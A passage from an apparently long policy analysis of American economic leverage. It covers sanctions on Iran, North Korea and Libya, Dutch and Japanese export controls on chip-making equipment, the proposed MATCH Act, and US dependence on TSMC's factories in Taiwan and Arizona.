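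Fighting resumed within two weeks, and the sixty-day period for reaching a final agreement ended on 17 August without one. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* reports that Washington has imposed more sanctions since then and that both countries are blockading shipping. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss renewed monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Inspectors have not been to the bombed sites since June 2025. They cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and they do not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

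Iran has leverage too, because it can withhold passage through the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian naval commander, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), said that traffic through the strait had dropped from over 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, a fall of about 95 percent if the figures are right. Higher fuel prices contributed to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, which gives Washington a reason to settle.

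The bombing did far more physical damage to Iran's programme than sanctions had. But bombing is a form of denial, and by early December 2026 neither the war nor the blockade had produced limits that inspectors could check, unlike the 2015 deal.

### North Korea and its two patrons

The United States has embargoed North Korea since the Korean War began in 1950, so it never had much trade to cut off and could only offer incentives. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for a promise of two power reactors, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and better relations. Miller says in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) that Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits, including the easing of sanctions, and that North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002, ending the freeze, and North Korea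 tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Later agreements were shorter-lived. In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its reactor at Yongbyon, and the next year it blew up the cooling tower. But the talks broke down over inspection, and it conducted another nuclear test in May 2009. A deal in February 2012 to exchange food aid for a pause in testing fell apart within weeks, when North Korea announced a satellite launch. It conducted further nuclear tests in February 2013, twice in 2016 and in September 2017, the last by far its largest. In Hanoi in February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon if the UN lifted its main economic sanctions. Trump thought this was too little, and the summit ended without an agreement.

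China was the country that could have hurt North Korea, since it accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade. It used some of this leverage in 2016 and 2017, when it voted for UN bans on North Korean coal, textiles and seafood, and in 2018 its imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent. Kim entered negotiations that year, though he had also just finished a run of successful missile tests and may have felt strong enough to talk.

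But Beijing did not cut off the oil and food that keep North Korea going. It dislikes the North's nuclear weapons, but it would probably dislike a collapse more, since that could bring refugees and perhaps American troops to its border. China has therefore had the same difficulty with North Korea as the United States had with Pakistan in the 1980s. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls building a bomb under the cover of a powerful patron "sheltered pursuit", a term that Anderson and colleagues adopt. A sheltered state can ignore American sanctions as long as its patron prefers tolerating the bomb to the alternatives.

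North Korea now has a second backer in Russia, with which it signed a defence treaty in 2024. This probably weakens China's leverage too. In September 2026 North Korea's foreign minister said that it would keep nuclear weapons "forever" (Hou, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*, 2026). In November Kim ignored an offer from Trump to meet and called for more weapons (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026). About a week later he made a state visit to China. O'Carroll sees the trip as proof that Kim can keep both patrons close while speeding up his weapons work (*In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties*, 2026).

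### Why Libya gave way

On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Like Iran, Libya had little American trade left to lose. The United States began restricting business with it in 1978 and banned nearly all trade in 1986. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

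Washington could offer to end all this, and no other great power was offering a substitute. Libya's economy ran on oil, and its ageing fields needed foreign investment and equipment. Gaddafi also had some reason to think concessions would be rewarded, because the UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999 once he surrendered the suspects.

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may have frightened Gaddafi, and that October American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. But Libyan envoys had already raised their weapons programmes in secret talks with the Clinton administration in 1999, so fear of invasion cannot explain why they began to bargain. Gaddafi also gave up little, because Libya was years from having a usable weapon. Many of the centrifuges were still in their crates when American and British experts came to collect them. In return, he got most American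 sanctions lifted within a year.

Alexander (2012), in *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*, compares Libya with South Africa and Iraq. He concludes that sanctions can be useful against weapons programmes, especially when combined with security assurances, but that threats of regime change give leaders a reason to keep those programmes. He argues that Congress makes this worse when it adds demands on other subjects. He expected the sanctions on Iran to fail unless Washington adjusted its policy, and the 2015 nuclear deal followed such an adjustment.

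### Doubts about relief

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government had already called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to attack. Miller counts Libya among several cases in which Washington punished an adversary that had limited its weapons programmes. Iraq dismantled its programmes after the 1991 war but stayed under crippling sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003 in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still running. Iran lost its sanctions relief even though it had complied with its nuclear deal.

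In the yielding condition, each of these episodes raised q, the chance that a state suffers the loss even if it complies. When one president can cancel a deal, each later year of promised relief is also less likely to arrive. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that Washington pulls out, a state promised fifteen years of relief can expect only about seven on average, and Iran got less than three.

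The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but can be overstated. Iran negotiated the 2015 deal after seeing what happened to Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, and it signed the memorandum of June 2026 four months after the United States attacked it during talks. Governments under enough pressure evidently still bargain with a country they distrust.

Distrust seems to change the kind of concession these governments will make. Libya let the United States fly its equipment to Tennessee and could not get it back when the bargain broke down. Iran kept its engineers and many of its centrifuges in 2015, so it could rebuild quickly after 2018. Its security chief now insists that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Tehran can see this as sensible insurance against another American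 withdrawal, but it means that even if Washington secured a deal, Iran would keep its nuclear options open.

Miller's remedies include consulting Congress more closely, so that both parties have a stake in a deal, and perhaps letting it vote to disapprove. But Congress had such a vote on the Iran deal in 2015. Opponents failed to block the agreement, and Trump abandoned it three years later. Such procedures can't replace the broad bipartisan agreement that Anderson and colleagues think made earlier American promises believable.

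Breaking a deal into small steps may be more practical, since neither side then has to trust the other for long. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in December that Iran does not trust the United States but would talk if Washington either met seven demands or took steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Qatar has drafted a step-by-step interim agreement, according to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026). The United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman, and nuclear talks would begin only after that. Washington objects to the arrangement with Oman, and as of 5 December neither government had accepted the draft.

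## Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making equipment

Since 2019 the United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan not to sell China machines for making advanced chips, including the chips used to train AI models. It had similarly wanted France to refuse to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant.

### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

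k × λ / NA

where

- λ is the wavelength of the light,
- NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and
- k depends on the factory's process and is about 0.3 in good conditions.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. They are called immersion machines because they hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. They can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines typically have an NA of only 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print features of about 12 nanometres.

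A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and causes more defects. China's SMIC made an advanced phone processor for Huawei this way in 2023. Because of this workaround, Washington also sought controls on equipment other than EUV.

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, also supplies most of China's immersion machines, and Japan's Nikon supplies some, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker, dominates the market for machines that coat wafers before exposure and develop them afterwards. It also competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in machines that deposit and etch thin films.

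An EUV machine makes its light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, and directs that light with almost perfectly smooth mirrors. ASML and its specialised suppliers took decades to develop the machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. As of July 2026 China still lacked stable domestic production of several critical types of equipment, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

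### The machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send one EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US export law normally covers a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department audited ASML's machine and found that the share of such parts was below that level.

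Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch. US officials raised the sale in several rounds of talks, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence. In January 2020 the Chinese ambassador warned that a refusal would damage relations. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

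There is no record of an American threat in 2019. But the Dutch had approved the same sale a year earlier, so they probably would not have stopped it without American pressure.

### October 2022 and the January understanding

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the American equipment for making them. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they worked for a foreign company. It did so because China could use such chips to modernise its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance, according to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

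The new rules left a gap, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling machines that their American competitors could not. President Biden met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and then Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and on 27 January officials from the three countries reached an understanding. They did not publish it, so nobody outside the talks knows exactly what the United States offered or threatened.

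From 23 July 2023, Japan required a licence to export 23 types of chip-making equipment to all but 42 friendly destinations. From 1 September, the Netherlands required one for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. Neither country's rules named China.

China used the delay to stock up, and its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Much of what it bought was older equipment that the Dutch rules did not cover, but the Dutch had also licensed some shipments of newer machines until the end of 2023. They partly revoked one of those licences shortly before it ran out, after a request from Washington, according to Bloomberg.

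### How the foreign direct product rule works

The 2019 audit showed the limits of counting American parts. The foreign direct product rule avoids this problem because whether it covers a product, such as a Japanese etching machine, depends on how the product was made.

1. The Commerce Department specifies American technology and software that brings a foreign product under US law. Chip-design programs are an important example.
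2. The etching machine is covered if its maker used that technology directly, or if it came from a plant whose main equipment depends on it. In December 2024 the department extended this to some machines that merely contain a chip that nobody could make without American technology.
3. The rule applies only to certain combinations of product, destination and user, such as this type of machine going to a listed Chinese factory.
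4. If all the conditions are met, the Japanese company needs an American licence, even though the machine never enters the United States. A company that ships without one risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American parts and software.
5. If Japan is on the list of exempt countries, the American licence requirement falls away and Tokyo decides.

The second step can cover almost any modern machine, because complicated machines contain many chips and American companies have about 85 percent of the market for chip-design software (Transatlantic Leadership Network, 2022).

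The December 2024 rule covered 24 types of equipment. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions in exchange for controls that Washington expected them to announce themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel received no exemption. In January 2025 the Dutch announced that they would require licences for more measuring and inspection equipment.

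An exemption is worth having because a government that refuses to act may lose the sales anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally's sales of some machine to China are worth 100. If the ally adopts no controls, Washington applies its own rule and blocks all but 20. If the ally adopts controls and gets the exemption, it can license a little more generously than Washington would and keep 30. The ally then does better by adopting controls, even if Washington threatens nothing else.

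In the yielding condition, this lowers B, the value of defiance, which economic threats in the nuclear cases mostly left alone.

The Dutch had already faced a similar choice. In October 2023 Washington cut the permitted share of American content to zero for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, and so claimed authority over those sales. In September 2024 the Dutch imposed their own licence requirement on both models, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. This returned the licensing decision to the Dutch, but ASML expected no effect on its earnings.

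### Servicing, and the bill in Congress

The Netherlands and Japan have resisted a ban on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that they still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in Chinese factories, including machines the companies could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers are barred from such work. Because chip-making machines need frequent adjustment and spare parts, a servicing ban would weaken factories that China has already equipped.

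A bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end the difference between American and allied controls. The House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give American agencies 90 days to list the critical equipment and the Chinese factories of concern. Allies that make such equipment would have 240 days from enactment to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones. The Senate sponsors' version would allow 150 days, according to Stanciuc.

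If an ally misses the bill's deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to the ally's machines and require an American licence for servicing them. The department can postpone this once, by up to 60 days, for governments that are taking steps it can verify. The bill also covers machines with any controlled American content.

The bill contains both a threat and an assurance, as Gerzhoy recommends, but the assurance is weaker. If an ally adopts matching controls after the deadline, American agencies "may" lift theirs. If the ally later weakens its controls, the agencies "shall" reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The bill also requires the ally's controls to have the same practical effect as the American ones, which removes most of the reward for complying. An ally could no longer license more generously than Washington, so in the example above it would keep 20 whether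 or not it acted. It would still have the right to issue the licences itself, but little discretion over them.

The sponsors argue partly on commercial grounds, complaining in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the United States restricts its toolmakers more than its allies restrict theirs, which "puts American companies last". The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version of the act, and in July the senators managing the annual defence bill planned to include it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position.

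The Dutch government has strongly opposed the bill. NL Times reported in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) that by June its ministers had gone to Washington twice within a short period to discuss it. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was also preparing for the bill to pass, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). By 5 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

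The Dutch are lobbying Congress to stop the threat from becoming law, a response that neither Seoul nor Taipei made in the 1970s. They have some chance of success because American politicians disagree about how hard to press.

### The sales at stake and China's counter-pressure

China spent $38 billion on imported chip-making equipment in 2024, which was 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to congressional committee figures cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Tokyo Electron got almost half its revenue from China in the spring quarter of that year. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026.

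IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That figure is plausible only if the bill stopped nearly all of ASML's business in China, which makes up a fifth of its sales, or about €9.4 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. ASML could bear the loss better than it could have in 2023, because AI demand brought it record sales of €11.7 billion in that quarter and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier.

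China can also punish an ally for helping Washington. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. The Asia Group treats this as retaliation for American controls, but the licensing applied to every buyer. In December 2024 China banned exports of these metals to American military users.

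Beijing has threatened Japan more directly. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned of severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of equipment. Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. According to the Centre for European Reform (2024), Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, was also reluctant to accept more American requests, partly because it feared Chinese retaliation.

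The Dutch saw in a related dispute how China could retaliate. In September 2025 their government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips. According to Dutch court papers, American officials had earlier said that the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US export restrictions. China blocked exports of the many Nexperia chips that pass through factories in China, and carmakers began to run short. In November, after China began allowing shipments again, the Dutch suspended the order.

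That was a much quicker retreat than any the Dutch have made over ASML. China's threats give both allies a good reason to go slowly and to avoid naming China, though this retreat does not prove that such threats have limited the equipment controls. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

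### Did the allies yield or agree?

Dependence on American protection does not explain the pattern well. Japan hosts about 50,000 American troops and faces China across the sea, so it needs that protection more than the Netherlands does. Yet the two governments moved within weeks of each other in 2023, and both refused to end servicing. There is no public sign that Washington linked its troop presence to chip equipment. Threatening to withdraw troops from Japan would make little sense, since exposing Japan to China would defeat the purpose of weakening China's military. Wanting to stay on good terms with their protector probably influenced both governments, though how much is unknown.

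American components and technology explain more, but only from 2023. In 2019, the Dutch gave in to American pressure over EUV just after American officials had found that they lacked the legal power to stop the sale. But for the older immersion machines, the United States claimed authority first and the Dutch adopted their own rule afterwards.

The United States also depends on ASML, which limits how Washington can use these components. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from its San Diego affiliate, Cymer. If Washington cut off all supplies, ASML could not deliver the machines that TSMC needs to make chips for Nvidia. To avoid this, the MATCH Act proposes limits on the end use of American components, so ASML could still buy them for machines going anywhere except the countries of concern. The threat is believable because carrying it out would cost American chip companies very little.

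The allies also shared some of the American aims. When the Dutch announced their rules in March 2023, they said they wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence on others and preserve their technological lead. According to CNAS (2026), the allies were "largely willing to cooperate" with American requests for tighter controls.

Their agreement seems to weaken for older machines. Factories use immersion machines to make chips for cars and household appliances as well as for AI. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that banning them could speed up China's efforts to replace the company. ASML has billions of euros at stake, but Dutch members of parliament also warned Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink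 MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch and Japanese probably restricted the most advanced equipment because they broadly agreed with Washington about it, though the Dutch needed a push to act. For older machines, the foreign direct product rule mattered more than agreement. Neither agreement nor pressure has yet secured the limits Washington wants on servicing.

### Denying others and restraining oneself

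In the nuclear cases, Washington mostly asked clients to give up something they wanted for their survival. The Netherlands and Japan are giving up sales, which are easier to concede than a bomb, especially when other customers want all the machines ASML can build. This case is therefore an easy test of American leverage, and success here is weak evidence that Washington could stop an ally from building an AI system that the ally thought essential to its defence.

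Denying goods to China is also harder because it depends on suppliers acting together. South Korea's nuclear restraint was useful to Washington whatever Taiwan did, but a Dutch ban on immersion lithography machines achieves much less if Japan's Nikon can fill the orders. Each supplier therefore has reason to wait for the others and to resent any exception. CNAS reports that the allies are frustrated to be giving up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell China some advanced AI chips. It also reports that they are confused because the executive branch seems open to business with China while Congress wants tighter controls.

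The closest nuclear precedent is France, which gave up its South Korean sale partly to get American help with its own arsenal. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, argues that Washington should similarly offer allies a stake in building new technology and stop exploiting their dependence. The House version of the MATCH Act offers them nothing similar, though it requires American agencies to report on any "additional incentives" that allies might need.

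## US dependence on Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the AI chips that American companies design, so the United States depends on a partner that relies on it for defence. Similar US dependence on Pakistan helped that country keep its nuclear programme in the 1980s, but Taiwan had nothing comparable to offer when it gave up its own programme in 1988.

### What each side could lose

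TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Ereli, whose figure comes from a 2022 book. Its share of AI chips outside China is probably at least as high, judging by Epoch AI's component data. Intel put its newest process into mass production in Arizona in 2025, but it has far less capacity than TSMC to make other companies' designs. New factories also take years to build and bring into production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

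In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut American output by 6.7 percent in the first year, and a Chinese blockade by 3.3 percent. These figures include the effects of financial panic and lost trade with China, so they overstate the effect of losing the chips alone. In a narrower 2023 study, economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated that a disruption in Taiwan could raise the price of logic chips, which include processors, by up to 59 percent for American manufacturers. Both estimates predate most of the AI investment boom, so the cost today is probably higher.

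Taiwan would lose far more. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would shrink its economy by 40 percent and a blockade by about 12 percent. TSMC gets about three quarters of its revenue from customers based in North America, and its factories need American design software and machines, as well as ASML's lithography equipment.

Washington showed how much control it has over TSMC's sales in May 2020, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's sales in 2019. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. It had announced its Arizona plant the day Washington extended the rule.

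Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* proposes three conditions for a smaller power to get leverage from a chokepoint. The larger power must be unable to replace the product easily, it must lose more than the smaller power if supplies stop, and the smaller power must be able to withstand retaliation. Taiwan meets the first condition better than almost any other supplier, but it fails the other two, so a threat to withhold chips from the United States would not be believable.

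### The "silicon shield"

Many Taiwanese think the chips protect them without Taiwan having to make any threat. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this idea in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in 2021. On this view, China will hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwan's chips too, and the United States will defend Taiwan to protect its own supply.

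If that is right, it also limits what Washington can demand. If the United States had to defend Taiwan's factories anyway, p and q in the yielding condition would both be close to zero, and threatening to abandon Taiwan would achieve nothing. France was in a similar position in the 1960s.

The United States supported Taiwan before it depended on the island's chips. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. The factories would probably stop working in a war. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers. This gives Washington a strong reason to deter an attack, but a weaker one to fight once production has stopped.

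American export controls have also weakened the argument as it applies to China. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making its more advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, but it now has less to lose in the area that matters most for AI.

Taiwan's chips have not secured it a steady supply of American weapons either. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that President Trump had declined to approve more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan while he was negotiating with China. His administration approved arms sales worth about $11 billion that December. Trump evidently thought he could delay some support without risking the chip supply, and he was probably right. US dependence on the chips seems to give the United States another reason to protect Taiwan, but it does not make that protection unconditional.

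### Tariffs, factories and the 2026 agreement

Until 2025 the US government mostly used subsidies to attract TSMC. The company's planned spending in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to more than $65 billion in April 2024, and the government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants. Trump preferred tariffs, and he had already threatened to tax imported chips when TSMC added $100 billion to its plans in March 2025.

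In April 2025 Trump announced a 32 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods but exempted chips, and nine days later he also exempted servers and most other computers. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, as Regfollower reported, but exempted those bound for American data centres. These exemptions are the clearest sign that dependence on TSMC restrained Washington. American companies would have paid much of a tariff on chips they could not buy elsewhere.

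The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted Taiwan to move production to the United States as well as invest there. In September 2025 he proposed that American factories make half the chips the United States needs. He rejected the silicon shield, arguing that Washington would be better able to defend Taiwan if it did not have to ship nearly all its chips across the Pacific during a war. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taipei would not agree to a 50-50 split. In January 2026 Lutnick spoke of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain and threatened a 100 percent tariff on companies that did not build in the United States. Cheng called the 40 percent target impossible.

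The two governments agreed to a looser arrangement that month. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20 percent.

The chip terms reward investment by exempting a quota of imports from Section 232 duties, which the president can impose on national-security grounds. A Taiwanese company can import 2.5 times the planned capacity of an American factory without paying these duties while it builds the factory, and 1.5 times the new capacity once the factory is finished.

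Suppose a company sells 100 million chips a year in the United States and plans a factory there that can make 40 million a year. During construction, it can import all 100 million free of these duties. Afterwards, it can make 40 million at the factory and import the other 60 million duty-free. A company therefore avoids the duties if it builds enough capacity for 40 percent of its American sales. That resembles Lutnick's target, but it requires far less relocation than moving 40 percent of Taiwan's industry because it applies only to sales in the United States.

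Taiwan made other concessions in the full trade agreement, which the two sides signed on 12 February, according to Hsiao's *A tariff truce with teeth*. The US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says Taiwan would cut or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers. Taiwan also planned to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment between 2025 and 2029.

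Washington's main concession was to lower a tariff it had imposed the year before. The new 15 percent rate was still higher than the one Taiwan had faced before April 2025, and it matched what Japan, South Korea and the European Union had negotiated. TSMC's near-monopoly therefore did not get Taiwan a better rate than theirs on its other exports. It helped more with chips, where Washington accepted quotas and did not insist on an even split.

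Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the general tariff did not authorise tariffs. Taiwan had made some of its concessions to reduce an illegal tariff. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so Washington could still threaten to impose tariffs on chips.

### Did the threats bring the factories?

On 16 July 2026, TSMC added another $100 billion to its planned American investment, raising the total to $265 billion. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the Commerce Department credited the January agreement. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2025 that the company was bringing better technology to Arizona faster because of its customers' demand for AI chips, AZ Big Media reported.

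Both explanations are probably partly right. TSMC would have needed many new factories in any case, but tariffs and quotas gave it a reason to put more of them in Arizona, where production costs more. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its overseas factories to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin over the next few years. TSMC can afford this because its gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

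The investment totals are a poor measure of what Washington has gained. At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, Wei mentioned an additional $100 billion, and Trump announced a new total of $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the July increase and that the total was still $265 billion (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). Wei had joked that he had to add $100 billion every time he met the president (黃, *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, 2026). TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide this year, so even $265 billion equals more than four years of its total investment at the current rate. The company could slow its spending in Arizona if demand or American policy changed.

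### Which technology may leave Taiwan

Taiwan's government has resisted sending technology abroad more firmly than sending money. Officials describe an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's foreign factories must stay at least two generations behind its best process at home. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* that the cabinet accepted the July investment but also backed more factories in Taiwan.

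The rule will be harder to apply as TSMC's Arizona factories catch up with those in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start its next full generation, A14, in 2028. Its second Arizona factory is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. It might then be only one generation behind, or two if officials count A16, an intermediate process, as a separate generation. Taipei can therefore loosen the rule through how it counts generations, without openly abandoning it.

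### The Netherlands and South Korea

The Dutch have gained little leverage from ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the export-control talks of 2022 to 2024. None of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". They delayed it mainly because they valued the alliance. The Dutch did gain some time, and American officials had restricted American toolmakers first, partly to win allied support.

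South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four fifths of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips in 2025. Micron, an American company, made most of the rest, so Washington has a partial substitute, but Micron could not expand quickly. In November 2025 Washington promised Seoul chip-tariff terms no worse than those it gave any comparable exporter, which in practice meant Taiwan. South Korea's position in memory protected it from worse treatment than Taiwan, but not from new threats. Two months after the promise, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told memory makers to build in the United States or pay a 100 percent tariff.

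### What changes as production moves to Arizona

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) describe a long construction schedule.

| Arizona factory | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Equipment due from the last quarter of 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
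| Third | 2 nanometres and A16 | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nanometres or better | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not yet specified | Construction began in December 2026, with no public production date |

The first factory already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, and Apple expects the campus to have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. But when Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory to make a finished AI chip. TSMC plans at least two packaging plants on the site.

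TSMC wants the Arizona campus to eventually produce more than 100,000 wafers a month. In 2025, before the latest expansion, Wei expected the campus to hold about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once complete. If North American customers buy three quarters of those chips, as they do of TSMC's total output, Arizona could meet about 40 percent of their needs. The July expansion could raise that figure, although TSMC is also adding capacity in Taiwan. The United States will therefore probably still depend heavily on Taiwan in 2030, but losing the island's factories would no longer cut off almost the entire supply of advanced chips.

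Washington will also gain legal power over the Arizona factories, because the Defense Production Act lets a president require factories in the United States, but not in Taiwan, to fill government orders first. TSMC would still control the engineers and the research behind each new process.

As this capacity grows, the United States could carry out threats against Taiwan with less harm to itself. A chip tariff would hurt American buyers less, and Taiwan would have more reason to fear that the United States might not defend it. Taiwan's bargaining position is therefore probably strongest now, before the second and third factories open. That gives it a good reason to keep the newest process at home for as long as it can, even while it welcomes the investment.

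## Conditions attached to American chips and cloud services

Most countries buy AI hardware and sell nothing that the United States needs as badly as it needs Taiwan's chips or Dutch lithography machines. Since 2023, Washington has sought concessions from some of these buyers in return for supplying the hardware. This is the closest AI counterpart to the reactor loan it withheld from South Korea in 1975.

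### Control, diffusion or leverage

American officials have never agreed on what chip exports are for. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) used dozens of interviews to distinguish three strategies.

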